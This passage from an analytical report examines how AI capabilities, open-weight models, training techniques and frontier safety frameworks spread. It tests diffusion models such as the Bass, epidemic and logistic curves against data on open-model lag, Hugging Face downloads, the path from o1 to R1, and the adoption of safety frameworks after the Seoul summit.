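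Sudden jumps in capability are also hard to fit into a model of diffusion as a smooth wave. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was around seven months ahead of the trend. If open models had stayed five months behind the old trend, they would have taken about a year to match Mythos Preview. In June, GLM-5.2 was still far behind. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a browser engine into a working attack, it earned 21% of the available points, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview.

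By September the difference had shrunk. Five months after Anthropic's announcement, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and it is easier for a model to share an ability than to match a score. Still, Barry's lag of six to seven months is also well short of a year. Open models seem to have jumped soon after the leaders did, which a wave equation with constant rates would not predict.

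### The catch-up date that passed

A chart that circulated online in June 2026 showed that open-weight models' lag on another Artificial Analysis index, the Intelligence Index, had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a straight line to the chart and projected that the lag would reach zero on about that date.

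Dborin didn't believe the forecast, and in the same article repeated the calculation for each of the 18 benchmarks for which Artificial Analysis publishes results. The average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. Much of the apparent catching up came from coding, where open models went from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag grew moderately.

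On 3 December, Raschka's calculation put the best open model 93 days behind. He used the Progress Index, so this is not an exact test of the original straight-line forecast, but open models had clearly not caught up. A forecast that the gap would stay at just under five months would have been off by about two months, and the straight-line forecast by about three.

The line failed partly because the average had improved quickly while coding caught up, which could happen only once. The line also wasn't based on a mechanism. If followers gain mainly by copying leaders, they have less left to copy as the gap shrinks, and they still need time to train and test a model, so the lag should level off above zero. Extending the straight line into 2027 would instead put open models ahead of closed ones, which could happen only if an open developer started to make discoveries before the closed ones did.

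In Mozilla's figures, the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Open models are 4.4 months behind, so closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in less than 11 months, in the summer of 2027. Like the last forecast, this one extends a recent difference in growth rates without a reason to expect it to last.

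### How developers catch up

Developers can catch up by working out a method independently, reading how others did it, or training on a better model's output. The history of GPT-3 shows how long working out a method independently once took. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 but kept its weights private. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. The first comparable model whose weights outsiders could obtain, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after GPT-3, and they had to apply for access. OPT-175B later proved noticeably worse than GPT-3, so the true lag was longer.

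Cost caused a large part of the delay. The final training run cost roughly $12 million for GPT-3 but only about $1.7 million for OPT-175B, mainly because newer chips did more work for the same price. Meta also needed a smaller core team, about 11 people compared with 25. The volunteer group EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 with about a sixth of the computing power and fell well short. This resembles the rank model, in which a falling price brings in new adopters. News of GPT-3 also mattered because it showed that very large language models were worth building. It may have brought forward similar work at DeepMind and Google by about six months, with a plausible range of one to 18 months.

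Published methods reduce the work of matching an existing model. OpenAI did not explain how it trained o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and DeepSeek needed 130 days to match it with R1. DeepSeek then published the weights and a description of the training, so later developers did not have to rediscover the approach.

Distillation is more direct. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer needs access to the stronger model but does not need to know how it works. Distillation is closer to infection than independent replication is, because it requires contact with a model that already has the ability. Once the new model's weights are public, other developers can use it as a teacher, and the original company cannot stop them.

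How much a developer can gain from distillation is disputed. A White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer consistently so, citing the cyber abilities of GLM-5.1 as an example. Open-weight models lag further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones, which fits the memorandum's account, but training on public test questions would produce the same pattern.

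Restricting access to a model partly tests whether followers depend on distillation. If they do, a capability that the public cannot query should spread more slowly. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, yet GLM-5.3 had similar abilities within months. This suggests that distilling Mythos Preview was unnecessary. It does not rule out distillation from other models, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5, another large advance in cyber ability, to the public in the same month.

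Computing power limits all of these routes, but followers need less of it than leaders. According to Epoch AI's data, training Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The estimate for GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, is about 11 times as high, though Epoch AI labels it speculative. The two models' ECI scores differ by less than two points. Better methods, distillation and knowledge of what works could each partly explain why Kimi K2.5 needed less computing power.

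Leading may still require far more computing power than following. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, where most of the best open models come from. More computing power lets a developer try many approaches that might fail, while a follower can concentrate on those that have already worked. If leading does require far more, Chinese developers could keep the lag short for years without closing it.

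### Release as a step

Access to an open-weight model does not pass from person to person like an infection, because it opens to everyone on the day the developer publishes the weights. With T for the release date and N for the number of people with an internet connection, the number with access is:

A(t) = 0 before T, and A(t) = N from T onwards

This is a step rather than an S-curve, so there is no early growth from which to estimate an imitation rate, and a forecaster has to predict T itself. That date depends only on the first developer to publish. Suppose five developers can build a model with some dangerous ability, and each has an independent 5% chance of releasing the weights in any month. The chance that at least one does so within six months is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If four of them decide never to publish, the six-month chance falls to 26%, but the chance of release keeps rising after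 that for as long as the fifth might publish. Persuading most developers to hold back therefore delays release without preventing it. A developer cannot reverse the step, and AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it.

People who are allowed to download a model may not have the hardware to run it. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes, while a high-end consumer graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took a year or less to match the frontier. A capability therefore spreads in at least two steps, first to people who can buy or rent servers and then, some months later, to people with a good home computer.

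Renting makes large models easier to run than their size suggests. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack six versions of the Firefox browser through flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Each working attack cost roughly $1,000.

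Skill also limits who can use open models, though less than it used to. In 2022, a strong computer science graduate might have needed three months to get a model the size of GPT-3 running independently. Companies now host open models and charge by the amount of text, so a customer can start within minutes. But a hosting company can see what its customers do and can refuse to serve them. Anyone who wants to avoid this oversight still needs the hardware and skill to run the model independently.

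### Models that nobody outside can test

Closed developers do not always release their best models, so the true lag can be longer than the measured one. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 but first described it publicly a year later. If a company completes a model three months before releasing it, an open model that is four months behind the release is seven months behind the company. Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company became more cautious about releasing its models, the measured lag would shrink even if open developers made no extra progress.

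Open developers also delay releasing weights. In July 2026, AISI was waiting to test Kimi K3 until Moonshot published the weights, which the company had promised for the end of that month. Until then, the model did not count as open. Other developers release the weights of only some of their models. Alibaba released the weights of a large Qwen3 model in July 2025 but offered the later Qwen3-Max only through its servers.

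One company's decision to withhold a model's weights can change the measured lag by months. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B brought open models level with closed ones in 2024, but in April 2026 the company released Muse Spark without its weights. Epoch AI gives Muse Spark an ECI score of 155.1, compared with 151.6 for Kimi K2.6, released the same month. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed Muse Spark's level two months earlier. If Meta had published the weights, the lag at release would have been about two months, compared with about five for Kimi under the stricter rule, even though Meta's technical ability would have been the same.

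Governments can change these decisions for many developers at once. According to Mozilla, the US government considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. A ban on American releases would have had little effect on the worldwide lag, because the best open models were Chinese. If Chinese developers had kept their weights private, the best open model on 3 December might have been Amazon's Ergo, and the lag would have been 177 days instead of 93.

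## Repository counts: how developers take up models and techniques

Publishing a model's weights makes it available everywhere at once, but developers still have to choose it. The largest public record of their choices is on Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than two million models. *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, a 2025 data set, shows what the site records for each model, including its upload date, number of downloads and any base model the uploader names. A base model is one that people adapt, often by fine-tuning it (continuing its training on new data).

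### What the counts include

Lambert and Brand explain in *The ATOM Report* (2026) that Hugging Face counts any web request for a model's files as a download. An automated test that fetches a model every night therefore adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that fetches it once and serves a million customers adds one. The count excludes downloads from other sites.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used the company's internal logs to remove some of this noise, counting at most one download per user per day. They also excluded downloads of models more than a year old from many results, because old software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses.

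Rules about which models to count can change the result. Longpre and colleagues put China's share of downloads at 17.1% and the American share at 15.8% among models less than a year old in August 2025. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives figures from the same project for popular new models, where China leads by 44.2% to 27.9%.

Counts of adapted models can differ by about a factor of two. In August 2026, Alibaba put the number of models derived from its Qwen family at more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face counted 151,448 in a report that month, quoted by Constellation Research. Uploaders do not always name a base model, and researchers disagree about whether a compressed copy counts as a new model.

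The download count on a model's official page also misses much of its use, because many people download versions made by others. In late January 2025, fdaudens, a Hugging Face user, counted 4 million downloads of DeepSeek models, of which 3.2 million were of such versions.

A small share of models accounts for most fine-tuning and downloads. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, found that 52 of 4,121 base models (1.3%) accounted for 80% of all fine-tuned versions, and 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of downloads. Hugging Face (2026) attributes 49.6% of all downloads to 200 models, but this may be a misreading, because Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for the 2,875 models that ranked in the top 200 in at least one week over five years.

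A curve fitted to the 52 successful base models describes how uptake of a successful model grows, but a newly released base model has only about a 1% chance of succeeding.

The total number of models is easier to forecast, at least for a few months. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) counted 74,970 models on 1 October 2022 and estimated that the number doubled every 22 weeks. After 22 weeks there were 145,306, 3% below the forecast. At the same growth rate, the site would have had about 7.9 million models by August 2025, but it had 1.88 million.

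### A curve borrowed from citations

Bhandari and colleagues tried to predict how many fine-tuned versions each base model would accumulate. They used a curve that Wang, Song and Barabási had developed in 2013 for citations of scientific papers:

c(t) = m(e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

Here c(t) is the number of fine-tuned versions t months after release, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The three parameters to estimate are λ, μ and σ:

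- Relative fitness, λ, measures how attractive the base model is and sets the final total.
- Immediacy, μ, sets the timing. Φ reaches one half when t = e^μ.
- Longevity, σ, determines how far interest spreads out over time.

The citation version sets m at 30, roughly the number of references in a paper. Fine-tuning has no equivalent, so Bhandari and colleagues set m to 1. The final total is then e^λ − 1, so moving λ from 5 to 6 raises it from about 147 to 402. Most of the growth comes after Φ reaches one half. With λ = 6, a base model has only 19 of its eventual 402 versions at that point.

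Differentiating the curve shows how it relates to the models used for products and diseases:

dc/dt = λ(c + m)f(t)

The function f(t) is the derivative of Φ((ln t − μ)/σ) with respect to t, and it rises after release and then falls towards zero. The c in the bracket represents imitation, since each existing version attracts more, while m allows growth to start from nothing, as outside influence does in the Bass model. This model differs from the Bass model mainly in what ends the growth.

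| Model | New adoption per unit of time | Why it slows |
|---|---|---|
| Bass | (p + qF)(1 − F) | Few potential adopters remain |
| SIR | βsi | Too few susceptible people remain for each case to replace itself |
| Citation curve | λ(c + m)f(t) | Interest fades with age |

Assuming that interest fades suits AI models better than assuming a fixed market, because one developer can fine-tune the same base model many times and can switch to a better one at any point. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the slowdown to newer models, but their equation has no term for them, so interest fades on the same schedule regardless of when a newer one is released. Norton and Bass's multi-generation model, by contrast, includes the successor's launch date.

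### Parameters that the data do not fix

In Bhandari and colleagues' table of the 50 base models with the most fine-tuned versions, the fitting failed for ten models and returned identical values. All ten were released in the second half of 2024, only months before the study, so the method failed on the new models that people would most want to forecast. These failures give reason to doubt Bhandari and colleagues' conclusion that the curve fits most models reasonably well.

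Another ten have a λ above 30,000. For Whisper Small, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, λ is about 294,605 and μ is about 91. Those values imply a final total with roughly 128,000 digits. Φ would reach one half only after e^91 months, far longer than the age of the universe.

Less extreme values of λ also imply impossible counts. A λ of 21.2 for Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small language model, implies that it will eventually have 1.7 billion fine-tuned versions. If time is measured in months, the fitted curve reaches 6.4 million after one year, more than three times the total number of models on Hugging Face in mid-2025. The published parameters can match the real counts only if the fit used a unit of time other than months.

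Extreme values like these usually mean that very different parameters fit the data about equally well. Suppose one base model has λ = 6, μ = 2 and σ = 1, and another has λ = 8, μ = 2.35 and σ = 1.15.

| Months since release | λ = 6 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 11 | 11 |
| 12 | 60 | 78 |
| Final total | 402 | 2,980 |

Six months of data could not distinguish the two, although one ends with seven times as many versions as the other. Estimating a ceiling from an early S-curve is difficult in the same way, but the exponential makes the errors larger here. A fitting program can keep raising λ and delaying the slowdown without making the fit noticeably worse.

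### The DeepSeek-R1 forecast

Bhandari and colleagues also applied the curve to downloads. They used 20 days of data to forecast that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days of its release, or by early April 2025.

R1's total was 10.9 million in September 2025, eight months after release, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. A cumulative total cannot fall, so the forecast was at least 119 times too high. Lambert and Brand put the total at 24.8 million on 23 May 2026, still less than 2% of the forecast.

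Comparing the projection with the whole market would have exposed the problem. The roughly 1,500 open language models that Lambert and Brand track had 339 million downloads in total by March 2025. For the projection to hold, R1 alone would have needed almost four times as many a month later. A linear projection would have been far more accurate. The count by fdaudens implies about 0.8 million downloads of official DeepSeek models in roughly the first ten days, and at that rate the total would reach roughly 6 million by day 75.

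Part of the error may come from counting downloads more than once. Longpre and colleagues note that Hugging Face publicly shows each model's downloads for the past 30 days, so adding up daily readings of that figure would count each download as many as 30 times. This is only a guess, because Bhandari and colleagues describe their data as total downloads. Even if it is right, the forecast would still be too high, because a thirtieth of 1.3 billion is 43 million, four times what R1 had reached by September.

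R1's later downloads also cast doubt on the idea that interest fades. The model gained about 14 million downloads between September 2025 and May 2026, more than in its first eight months, although DeepSeek and its rivals had released several better models by then. Many of these downloads may be automated requests, which continue after people have stopped using the model, so downloads alone can't show whether R1 still had as many real users.

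Lambert and Brand divide a new model's downloads by those that the tenth-ranked model in its size class had at the same age. A score above 1 means that the new model is on course for the top ten. In *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)*, Lambert (2026) hoped to identify the most influential models within 30 to 90 days.

Scores from the first week are a poor guide to later scores. MiniMax M2.1 scored 4.2 after seven days but 0.8 after 90, while Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 to 9.6. The scores also depend on the comparison group. The seven-day score for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B fell from 43 in Lambert's first version to 19 after the baseline changed. Nobody has yet published a test of how well a 30-day score predicts use a year later.

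### Family trees and broadcasts

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used declared base models to build family trees from 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The ten largest families grew along S-curves. Those curves alone might suggest that models spread from developer to developer like an infection.

Laufer and colleagues measured the structural virality of model family trees, which is the average number of links between two models in a tree. If 100 people each adapt the same base model, the average is just under 2. If each person instead adapts the previous person's version, forming a chain, the average is 34. Most large families had low values, which suggests that they spread mainly by broadcast from one source, although a few lines of descent ran to nearly 40 generations.

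Their counts also give a rough reproduction number. The trees contain 191,072 fine-tuning links, and in 40,922 of these the parent was itself a fine-tuned model, so each fine-tuned model led to about 0.21 others on average. An infection with a reproduction number of 0.21 would soon die out, so these trees grow mainly because developers keep fine-tuning the original models. The true number is somewhat higher, because many uploaders do not declare a parent and recent models have had little time to be fine-tuned further.

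Developers may still influence one another in ways the trees do not record. Someone can read a colleague's tutorial and then fine-tune the original model, which the trees would show as a broadcast from that model. However, *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) found that 89% of developers on Hugging Face had no collaborators there.

Laufer and colleagues also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, judging by their descriptions on the site. If the models had inherited the parent's traits with random changes, each would resemble the parent more than the other. The result suggests that a common influence leads developers to make the same changes independently, such as narrowing a multilingual model to English or letting software write the documentation.

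### The switch to Chinese base models

In August 2024, 44% of new models adapted from major language models were based on one of Meta's. By February 2026, Meta's share had fallen to 11%, and Qwen's had risen to 69% from 1% in January 2024. Total downloads changed more slowly because they include years of past use. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads only in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models led by 1.15 billion downloads to 723 million.

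A logistic curve through Qwen's two figures has a very fast growth rate, r = 2.6 a year, but fits the path between them badly. It puts Qwen's share at 24% in May 2025, when the actual share was already at least 40%. Lambert and Brand date the rise to the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, and Qwen's share grew only slowly for much of the year after May 2025. Developers seem to have moved in steps, in response to new products.

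Better models could explain the switch even if developers didn't imitate one another. The best Chinese open model overtook the best American one on two public rankings in late 2024. If every developer picks the strongest model that fits their hardware, a model that is only slightly better can be adopted much more widely.

A model's ability does not fully explain how often it is downloaded. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* rates GPT-OSS 120B as slightly less capable than MiniMax M2, a Chinese model of similar size. Yet after six months GPT-OSS had about 20 times the downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its class, while M2's successor dropped out of the top ten within three months. GPT-OSS may have benefited from OpenAI's reputation and from support in software that developers already used.

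Qwen's recent growth also fits a broadcast better than simple imitation. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's finding that developers added 180 to 210 Qwen-based models a day throughout the first seven months of 2026. The total must have grown by more than a third in that time, so if each existing model attracted new ones at a constant rate, the daily number should have risen by about as much. However, Qwen is a series of models, and the daily number may have stayed steady because rising interest in one offset falling interest in another.

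### How techniques spread

Techniques are harder to track than models because a developer can use a technique without declaring it. For a study by Longpre and colleagues, trained annotators examined 2,875 popular models and recorded how their developers had built them. The table gives the share of downloads that went to models using each of three techniques. The 2025 figures run to August.

| Technique | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
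|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | 0.7% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Quantisation | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Model merging | 0.0% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The best-known kind of parameter-efficient fine-tuning is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Microsoft researchers published in June 2021. A developer leaves a large matrix of weights W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

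W′ = W + BA

LoRA fine-tunes a model by leaving a large weight matrix unchanged and training two smaller matrices whose product is added to it. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, the two smaller matrices together contain about 65,500, or 0.4% as many, so fine-tuning needs much less memory. But LoRA was rare on Hugging Face until after August 2022, when Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thousands of people then used LoRA to teach it new artistic styles. A curve based on contact between researchers would not have predicted this growth, because it depended on the release of a model that many people wanted to adapt.

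Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and a growth rate of r = 1.26 a year passes almost exactly through the three figures from 2023 onwards, and predicts 33% for 2026. A curve with a ceiling of 50% fits nearly as well and predicts 27%.

But many of the people counted in this curve never decided to adopt quantisation. Three organisations that mostly repackage other developers' models, often by quantising them, accounted for more than 22% of downloads of recent models. When one of them quantises a popular model, everyone who downloads that version uses the technique, whether or not they have heard of it.

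Model merging combines the weights of several models into one. Its share of downloads rose to 3.8% and then fell by almost two thirds, a fall that neither a logistic nor a Bass curve can produce. Developers may still have used merging more as its share fell, because total downloads were growing quickly.

Mixture-of-experts models activate only some of their weights for each piece of text. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. In 2025 such models received only 1.6% of downloads, seven times their earlier share. But in Lambert and Brand's list of the ten most downloaded models with more than 250 billion parameters, eight are mixtures of experts, and the other two are versions of Llama 3.1 405B. This fits the rank model, because the saving in computation matters most to developers with the biggest models. The technique therefore looks either marginal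 or dominant depending on who counts as a potential adopter.

Software defaults can spread a practice too. Liang and colleagues found that in October 2022, 44% of models had a model card, a document describing a model's uses and limits. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% in 2025. But about 30% of adapted models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", and an adapted model's card was on average half as long as its parent's. Some of the increase therefore came from tools that write a card for every model, without the developer deciding to document it.

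Few studies have fitted diffusion models to AI techniques. *Toward a new AI winter?* describes one by Lee and Oh (2020), who used software to sort American AI patents by topic and then applied the Bass model to them. They found that different areas of AI had different life cycles, and that their paths depended strongly on incentives specific to each area. Using a single p and q for "AI techniques" would hide those differences.

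Patents are also an indirect measure of adoption, because one company can file fifty on a method that another uses for years without filing any.

### From o1 to R1: copying or parallel discovery?

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November, and Alibaba published the weights of another, QwQ-32B-Preview, eight days later. DeepSeek released its full model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview.

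Such close timing could easily happen without contagion. Suppose ten developers were working towards the same method and, once one had found it, each of the others had a 50% chance of finding it independently within a year. The chance that at least two of them would find it within 130 days is 62%. If each had only a 10% chance per year, that figure would be 4%. The dates are therefore informative about contagion only if we know how close the followers already were to finding the method.

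DeepSeek was close. R1 learned largely by reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a computer could check. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer i gets a score:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

In the simplest case, the reward rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight answers are correct, those two score +1.73 and the other six score −0.58. Training then makes the reasoning behind the higher-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek published this algorithm in February 2024, in a paper on its mathematics model, seven months before o1-preview came out.

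Distillation was the only way DeepSeek could have copied o1 directly, and OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek's researchers have said that R1's success did not depend on rivals' outputs, according to Scientific American. They also acknowledged that the underlying model, trained on web text, had probably absorbed some AI-generated material, according to Particle News. DeepSeek has an obvious interest in this account, but the earlier algorithm is evidence that its researchers developed the central method themselves.

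They still learned from OpenAI's o1 that training a model to reason at length was worth the effort, as GPT-3 had shown for very large models. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber called this stimulus diffusion, in which people learn that something is possible and then work out their own way of doing it. His examples include Sequoyah, who invented a script for Cherokee after seeing English writing that he could not read. Stimulus diffusion would also explain why two Chinese companies showed reasoning models within eight days of each other. According to Particle News, the final training run for R1 took only 80 hours, so most of the 130 days must have gone on other work.

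An epidemic model represents this kind of influence poorly, because OpenAI's announcement was a common shock that reached every laboratory on the same day. Only laboratories with suitable methods and enough computing power could respond quickly, so the delay before each one responded measures how prepared it was more than how often it was in contact with OpenAI.

The response to R1 is much clearer evidence of copying, because DeepSeek described its method. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face wants to reverse-engineer DeepSeek’s R1 reasoning model* (2025) reported within eight days of the release that Hugging Face engineers had begun to recreate the model. They had to fill in gaps because DeepSeek had kept its training data and parts of the process private. By March they had confirmed some of DeepSeek's claims, according to Tech Brew's *What DeepSeek has meant for open model developers* (2025).

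Most developers did not need to reproduce the training. DeepSeek had used R1's reasoning to fine-tune six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, and published those as well. Lambert and Brand counted 24.7 million downloads of the 32-billion-parameter version by May 2026, almost exactly as many as for R1 itself. A forecaster who tracked only the laboratories that had mastered the training method would have missed those users.

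## Company documents: the uptake of safety practices by laboratories

Safety practices have no download counts and most take place inside companies, so researchers have to date their spread from what the companies publish. Frontier safety frameworks are the easiest to track, because companies date them and METR, which introduced the idea in 2023, keeps a list of them.

### Twelve frameworks in seventeen months

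Sixteen AI companies signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more signed later. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. The companies also agreed to set limits on risk and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk within those limits.

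METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* described three frameworks in August 2024. The 2025 edition listed twelve in March and again in a December update. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) gathered every public version he could retrieve and found no additional companies by September 2026. The table shows when each company first published a framework.

| Company | First framework |
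|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 |
| Naver (South Korea) | 17 June 2024 |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 6 February 2025 |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 |
| xAI (draft) | 10 February 2025 |
| Cohere (Canada) | 11 February 2025 |
| NVIDIA | 17 February 2025 |

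Five companies had a framework by August 2024, two more than METR covered that month. The total also depends on what qualifies as a framework. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither among the twelve. The other six signatories (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) had published no comparable document.

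### A logistic forecast

In the spring of 2025, a forecaster could have fitted a logistic curve to these figures, with the 20 signatories as the ceiling. The table shows four such fits, each using two points, which are enough to determine the curve once the ceiling is set.

| Points used | Growth rate a year | Forecast for December 2025 | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in August 2024, 12 in March 2025 | 3.7 | 19.2 | 19.9 |
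| 5 in August 2024, 12 in March 2025 | 2.6 | 18.2 | 19.7 |
| Exact dates of the fifth and twelfth frameworks | 2.4 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| Exact dates of the first and fifth frameworks | 2.3 | 18.2 | 19.6 |
| Actual number | – | 12 | 12 |

All four forecasts are at least six companies too high by December 2025, and the error grows after that. Chance is unlikely to explain the error, even with so few companies. In a version of the last curve where each adoption is a random event, the probability that no company joins between 17 February and mid-December 2025 is about one in 10,000. If growth were half as fast, the probability would still be under 1%.

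The last curve also shows that a single successful forecast can be misleading. Someone who knew only the first five dates would have predicted 11.9 frameworks for 17 February 2025, when there were 12. But the same curve gives 11.4 for 2 February, when there were five, and it was right for only about a day, as the actual number jumped past it.

The model fits poorly even with a lower ceiling. A ceiling of 12, chosen with hindsight, reproduces the plateau, but the curve through the first and fifth dates then gives nine companies at the start of February 2025, still almost twice the actual number.

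### A deadline instead of an epidemic

Seven of the twelve companies published their first framework within fifteen days, around the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, the deadline they had agreed to in Seoul. The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report*, but all of that growth came in those fifteen days.

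A common-shock model describes this more simply. If A₀ companies have adopted before a deadline T, and a share s of the rest meet it, the number of adopters is:

A(t) = A₀ before T, and A(t) = A₀ + s(K − A₀) from T onwards

Here K is 20, A₀ is 5 and s is 7/15, or 47%. The next table compares this model with the logistic curve through the first and fifth dates.

| Period | Logistic | Common shock | Actual new frameworks |
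|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2024 to 2 February 2025 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 17 February 2025 | 0.5 | 7 | 7 |
| 18 February 2025 to early September 2026 | 7.7 | 0 | 0 |

The 7 in the middle row is not a successful prediction, because s was calculated from the jump itself. The two zeros and the date of the jump are better evidence. The date could have been predicted in May 2024, when the deadline was already public. The model is useful for predicting when adoption will happen but nearly useless for predicting how much, since it gave no way to know beforehand whether two companies would comply or fifteen.

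The publication dates make it implausible that each adoption tipped the next company over its threshold, though such a threshold cascade can also produce a jump followed by a plateau. Microsoft published its framework two days after G42, and Amazon published one day after Microsoft. Writing a policy and getting lawyers and executives to approve it takes longer than that, so most of these companies must have started work before they could read one another's frameworks.

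Smaller clusters appear around other events. Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the Seoul summit, and Naver and Magic followed within six weeks after it. Legal deadlines have a similar effect on revisions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic published a separate compliance framework on 19 December 2025. The next version of xAI's framework is dated 30 December, two days before California's law requiring such documents took effect.

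Contagion still played a part at an earlier stage. The Seoul commitments took inspiration from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). These three companies therefore influenced the other signatories through a text that governments negotiated and broadcast to all of them at once. An epidemic model cannot represent this well, because the summit changed both how many companies were exposed to the idea and when they acted.

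The deadline had no penalty, and eight of the twenty signatories missed it. Nine of the eleven American signatories have published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. None of the three Chinese signatories had done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). American companies may influence one another more, or they may respond to the same customers, critics and expected laws. Twenty companies are too few to separate these explanations, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in fifteen.

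### What the later frameworks left out

The frameworks differ a great deal, but a count of adopters treats them as identical, like doses of tetracycline or bags of hybrid seed. METR identified nine elements that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common, then checked how many of the nine later frameworks contained each element.

| Element | Nine later companies, March 2025 | Same companies, December 2025 |
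|---|---|---|
| Plan for updating the policy | 9 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 8 | 8 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 8 | 9 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the policy | 7 | 9 |
| Capability thresholds | 6 | 6 |
| Timing of tests | 6 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 5 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 4 | 5 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full ability | 4 | 4 |

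In March 2025 the nine later companies had 57 of a possible 81 elements, or 70%. All nine promised to update their policies, which takes little effort. Fewer than half said when they would stop developing a model, a commitment that could lose a company its place in the market. This fits the idea that competition slows the spread of a practice more when adopting it could hurt a company's business. However, the first three companies necessarily have all nine elements, because METR chose the elements from their frameworks. If METR had started from Naver's framework instead, the other companies' frameworks would look incomplete.

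Much of the rise from 57 to 62 elements by December was not diffusion within the group. Three of the six additions concern Cohere and NVIDIA, which had not issued new versions of their frameworks, so METR must have read the same text differently. The total for the timing of tests stayed at six only because Meta gained that element in METR's table while xAI lost it, so the totals alone do not show either change.

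The risks covered also changed as the idea spread. Cohere's framework deals with malware and discriminatory output that might affect its business customers, and gives little attention to catastrophes. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks in the second version of its framework, in April 2025. Five months later Google DeepMind, whose first framework was similar to OpenAI's, added a similar risk, harmful manipulation.

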